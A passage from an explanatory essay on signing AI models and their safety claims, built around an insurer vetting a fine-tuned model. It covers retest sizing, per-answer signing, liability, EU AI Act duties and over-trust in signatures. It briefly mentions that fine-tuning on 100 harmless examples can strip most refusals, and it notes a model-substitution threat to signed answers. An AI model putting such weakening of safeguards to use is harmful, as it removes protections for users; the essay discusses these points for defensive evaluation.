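Suppose the insurer wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about their policies. The insurance software firm offers its fine-tuned version of Heron, with a valid signature on the files and a signed bill of materials that identifies Heron by its digest. The firm also supplies Larkfield's signed claim that Heron refused all 500 prompts, along with a brochure that calls the assistant safe for customers. The firm has not tested its own version.

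The insurer's gate should accept a safety score only if the digest in the claim matches the file about to load. Larkfield's claim contains Heron's digest, so the gate would reject it. A rule that required only a signed safety score would have let the model through, even though fine-tuning often weakens refusals.

| Claim | What the insurer can check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| These are the firm's files | The signature, the firm's identity, the log entry and the list of withdrawn claims | Accept |
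| The files can't run hidden code | The format and a malware scan | Accept if both are clean, otherwise refuse the files |
| The model came from Heron | Its weights against Heron's, which are public | Accept if they match closely |
| The firm trained it only on past insurance cases | Very little | Accept provisionally, and make the firm promise it in the contract |
| Heron refused all 500 prompts | Larkfield's signature | Accept for Heron, but retest the firm's model |
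| The assistant is safe for customers | Nothing, because the brochure names no test | Refuse to rely on it |

The insurer can calculate the retest's size from its own traffic. Suppose it expects 1,000 dangerous requests a year and will tolerate about one harmful answer, a failure rate of 0.1%. If a test of 500 prompts produced no harmful answers, the model could still give about six a year, so the insurer needs about 3,000 prompts with no harmful answers. At 200 tokens per prompt and answer, and at the GPU price that Schnabl and colleagues reported, computing would cost about 72 cents.

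The prompts should resemble what customers type, and the assistant should run with the same instructions and documents as in service. The insurer also needs to test the assistant on the insurer's own policies. The assistant is more likely to wrongly tell a customer that flood damage is covered than to explain how to make a weapon, and Larkfield never tested for errors about coverage.

Suppose the model gives nine harmful answers to the 3,000 prompts. The estimated failure rate is 0.3%, or three harmful answers a year, and the 95% upper bound is about 0.5%, or five a year. The insurer should keep the model in quarantine and send the nine answers to the firm. If the firm repairs the model, the new file needs another test with fresh prompts. Meanwhile, the insurer's staff could use the model to draft replies that they check before sending.

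### How a customer could learn which model answered

The insurer's customers see only a chat window. Flores (2026) points out in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* that an answer from a hosted model comes with nothing that lets the recipient verify which model produced it.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes that whoever runs the model should sign every answer. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. It is one person's proposal, not an IETF standard, and this version was due to expire on 2 October 2026. If the insurer ran the assistant on its own servers, the system would work like this:

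1. The insurer creates a signing key for this installation of the model and signs a statement that ties the key to the digest of the weights.
2. For each answer, it signs a record containing hashes of the question and the answer, the model's name and digest, the time, and a number that it uses only once.
3. The customer's app fetches the insurer's public keys from a standard web address and checks the signature.
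4. The app checks that the answer is recent, within about five minutes, and that it hasn't seen the one-time number before. This stops an attacker from passing off an old answer as a new one.
5. The app can also compare the model's digest with a list of versions it accepts.

An auditor could trace the records from the installation back to the signed weights, and then to a signed Merkle root of the training data.

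This would help a customer in a dispute. If the assistant said that flood damage was covered, the insurer couldn't easily deny that the assistant had said so. But the app would have to save the key and the signed records along with the answer. Sharif recommends replacing these keys at least monthly and keeping each old key public for another 30 days. After that, a customer would need the insurer's own archive to check the signature. The insurer would also have to deliver each answer exactly as signed, without adding even a greeting.

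The signature alone doesn't show that the named model wrote the answer. To save money, the insurer could run a cheaper model and sign its answers with the key for the better one. Sharif lists this substitution as a threat and includes a field for hardware attestation in the installation record. Hardware that measured the weights and let only the named model use the key would help, much as in the audit protocol of Schnabl and colleagues. In *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, Tsyrulnikov (2026) proposes signed receipts for models that run in protected hardware, and treats a receipt as evidence rather than a verdict. Someone still has to check the hardware's attestation.

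Sharif's chain also has no separate stage for fine-tuning. A quantized copy gets a record that names its source model, but the record for a set of weights refers only to training data. The insurance software firm could sign its version as a new model, and a customer who followed the chain back would find no mention of Heron.

### Who pays when a claim is false

People who visit a website normally have no signed contract with its certificate authority. Instead, authorities publish terms for relying parties. These typically require relying parties to check that a certificate is still valid, and they limit what the authority will pay. Under the CA/Browser Forum's baseline rules, an authority warrants to people who reasonably rely on a valid certificate that it followed a procedure for checking control of the domain. An authority that followed the rules may disclaim liability beyond what its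 own policy promises.

For extended validation certificates, the forum has traditionally not let an authority limit its liability for provable losses to less than $2,000 per relying party per certificate. Let's Encrypt, which issues ordinary certificates for free, tells its subscribers that it can't accept liability for losses.

Even a promise of modest compensation can be worthless after a large failure. If a person at each of the 298,140 internet addresses that checked DigiNotar's rogue Google certificate had won $2,000, DigiNotar would have owed about $596 million, and it went bankrupt soon after the failure. Most of those people would also have struggled to put a price on having a stranger read their email.

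Developers of open models usually promise even less in their licences. Many release models under the Apache 2.0 licence, "as is" and without warranties, and leave users to decide whether they are suitable. The MIT licence and Meta's Llama licences contain similar disclaimers. A certificate authority at least vouches for a narrow statement about a domain, while the developer of an open model typically doesn't warrant that the model works at all. Contracts for hosted models can be more generous. Some developers have agreed to cover business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, though this doesn't compensate a customer for a false safety score.

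If Larkfield signs a safety score and also releases Heron "as is", a deployer can't assume that the score is a warranty. A court might have to decide whether the deployer relied on the score when it agreed to the licence, and the answer could differ between countries. Disclaimers generally do little to protect a company that commits deliberate fraud, and if the score were fraudulent, the signature would help prove that Larkfield issued it.

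The Coalition for Secure AI exaggerates when it writes that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature can help Larkfield show that someone else altered the model, but if the unaltered model fails, the signature ties Larkfield to it more firmly. The coalition also leaves consumers responsible for ensuring that their own AI systems meet the required standards.

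The insurer's best chance of compensation is a paid contract with the insurance software firm. Apache 2.0 lets a company that redistributes a model sell a warranty, but only on its own behalf, so the firm can't commit Larkfield to anything. The contract could name the model's digest, the test and the minimum score, and require the firm to report a withdrawn claim within a day and pay for a new test. The firm would then have a financial reason to test its model before signing anything.

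### What EU law requires developers to pass on

The EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, gives some companies a right to information about the models they build on. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually its developer, must give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their AI systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

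*Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, size, licence and technical requirements, as well as the type and origin of the data used to train and test it. The list doesn't include safety test results. Providers must document their evaluation results for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which can request them, but Article 53 doesn't give deployers the right to do so.

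Free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if their developer publishes the weights, along with information about the architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones. Larkfield could therefore release Heron without preparing this documentation for anyone. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

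A fine-tuner can become a provider too. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only if fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether fine-tuning took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. If Heron has seven billion weights and Larkfield trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

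6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²³ operations.

Heron's total of about 6.3 × 10²³ operations is above 10²³, where the Commission generally starts to treat a language model as general-purpose, and far below 10²⁵, where the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable. If the insurance software firm trained three times on 5,000 past cases of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or a millionth of Heron's total. To reach the threshold of a third of Heron's total, or 2.1 × 10²³ operations, it would need to train on about five trillion tokens.

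If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. A fine-tuner that crosses it has to document only its own changes and new data. If the original model had systemic risk, though, the fine-tuner also takes on the extra duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms the one-third figure and says that most fine-tuning will fall below it. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of changes in safety. Researchers have removed most of a model's refusals with 100 harmless examples, which takes a tiny fraction of the threshold. The threshold also leaves the insurer with no right to documentation under Article 53 from either of its two suppliers, because Larkfield is exempt and the firm isn't a provider of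 a general-purpose model.

*Article 25* would give the insurer more if it used the model for a purpose that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as setting prices for health insurance. The provider of the pricing system and the supplier of the model would have to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. This rule exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models.

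The July 2026 amendment added detail about what the original provider must give a company that turns its AI system into a high-risk one. If the insurer adapted the firm's customer assistant to set health insurance prices, the insurer would become the provider of the high-risk system. The firm would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the insurer access for testing where relevant. The firm could avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system.

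It is less clear how this would reach Larkfield, which may never have heard of the insurer. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, recommends that information pass down the chain through existing contracts, so the insurer would ask the firm and the firm would ask Larkfield. He would limit the duty to share information to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. That would protect developers from requests by strangers, but the insurer might get nothing from Larkfield, whose only link to the firm may be a free licence. Microsoft and Apple were among the companies that supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared, and large suppliers would benefit from a narrow duty.

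The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the two high-risk dates, which had been 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The table combines the FAQ with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
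| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as health insurance pricing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

### Whether a signed claim protects a deployer in law

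None of these provisions lets a deployer treat a supplier's signed safety claim as proof that the deployer has met its own duties. Article 53 creates a presumption of conformity for providers of general-purpose models who follow European harmonised standards, but only for the duties those standards cover. The presumption doesn't extend to a deployer that accepted a signed score. If the insurer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, it has to show that the whole system complies, whatever Larkfield signed.

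Signed claims can still be useful as evidence of what the insurer knew, which file the information concerned and who supplied it. The written agreement under Article 25 could require the firm to supply them. An outside evaluator could also check sensitive information and pass on only its conclusion. Schnurr notes that Article 25 gives this arrangement no legal basis of its own, so the parties would have to set it up by contract.

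EU law gives stronger protection to people who rely on some other signed statements. Under the eIDAS Regulation, if an approved issuer of "qualified" certificates for electronic signatures breaches its duties and causes damage, it is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise. A similar rule for AI evaluators would give deployers a legal reason to rely on evaluators' scores. It would also require an agreed definition of a properly conducted safety test, and evaluators might refuse to assess risky models or charge much more to assess them.

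Some of this could change, because the Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In December 2025 the Commission was also planning to develop guidelines during 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, 2025).

### Whether signatures would make people too trusting

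A signed claim could do harm if people trusted it more than they should. This happened with the padlock icon in web browsers. The padlock meant that the connection was encrypted and the certificate was valid for the domain, but many people thought it meant that the website was trustworthy. Google reported that only 11% of participants in a 2021 study correctly understood the icon. By 2023, when Chrome replaced it, nearly all phishing sites displayed the padlock.

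A manager who sees "signed" beside a safety score could make the same mistake and cancel the insurer's retest. Supporters of signing can reply that companies already rely on unsigned model cards, which a publisher can quietly edit or later disown. A signature at least establishes who made the claim and which file it describes.

That reply is convincing only if people check signed claims as carefully as unsigned ones. Suppose 100 deployers are considering a model with a flaw that a retest would catch. If 40 of them retest when the model card is unsigned, but only 20 do when it is signed, then signing puts 20 more flawed models into service. To be worth having, signing would have to prevent more than 20 equally bad outcomes, for example by catching swapped files. Researchers could measure the real effect by showing buyers the same model card with and without a signature and asking which tests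 they would run.

Chrome no longer shows the padlock, but it still uses encryption, checks certificates, and warns people when a certificate fails. Model hubs could likewise check signatures in the background and interrupt the user only when a check fails. Instead of a "signed" badge, the page for the insurance software firm's model could read: "The base model, Heron, refused 500 of 500 prompts in Larkfield's test. We have no test results for this version."
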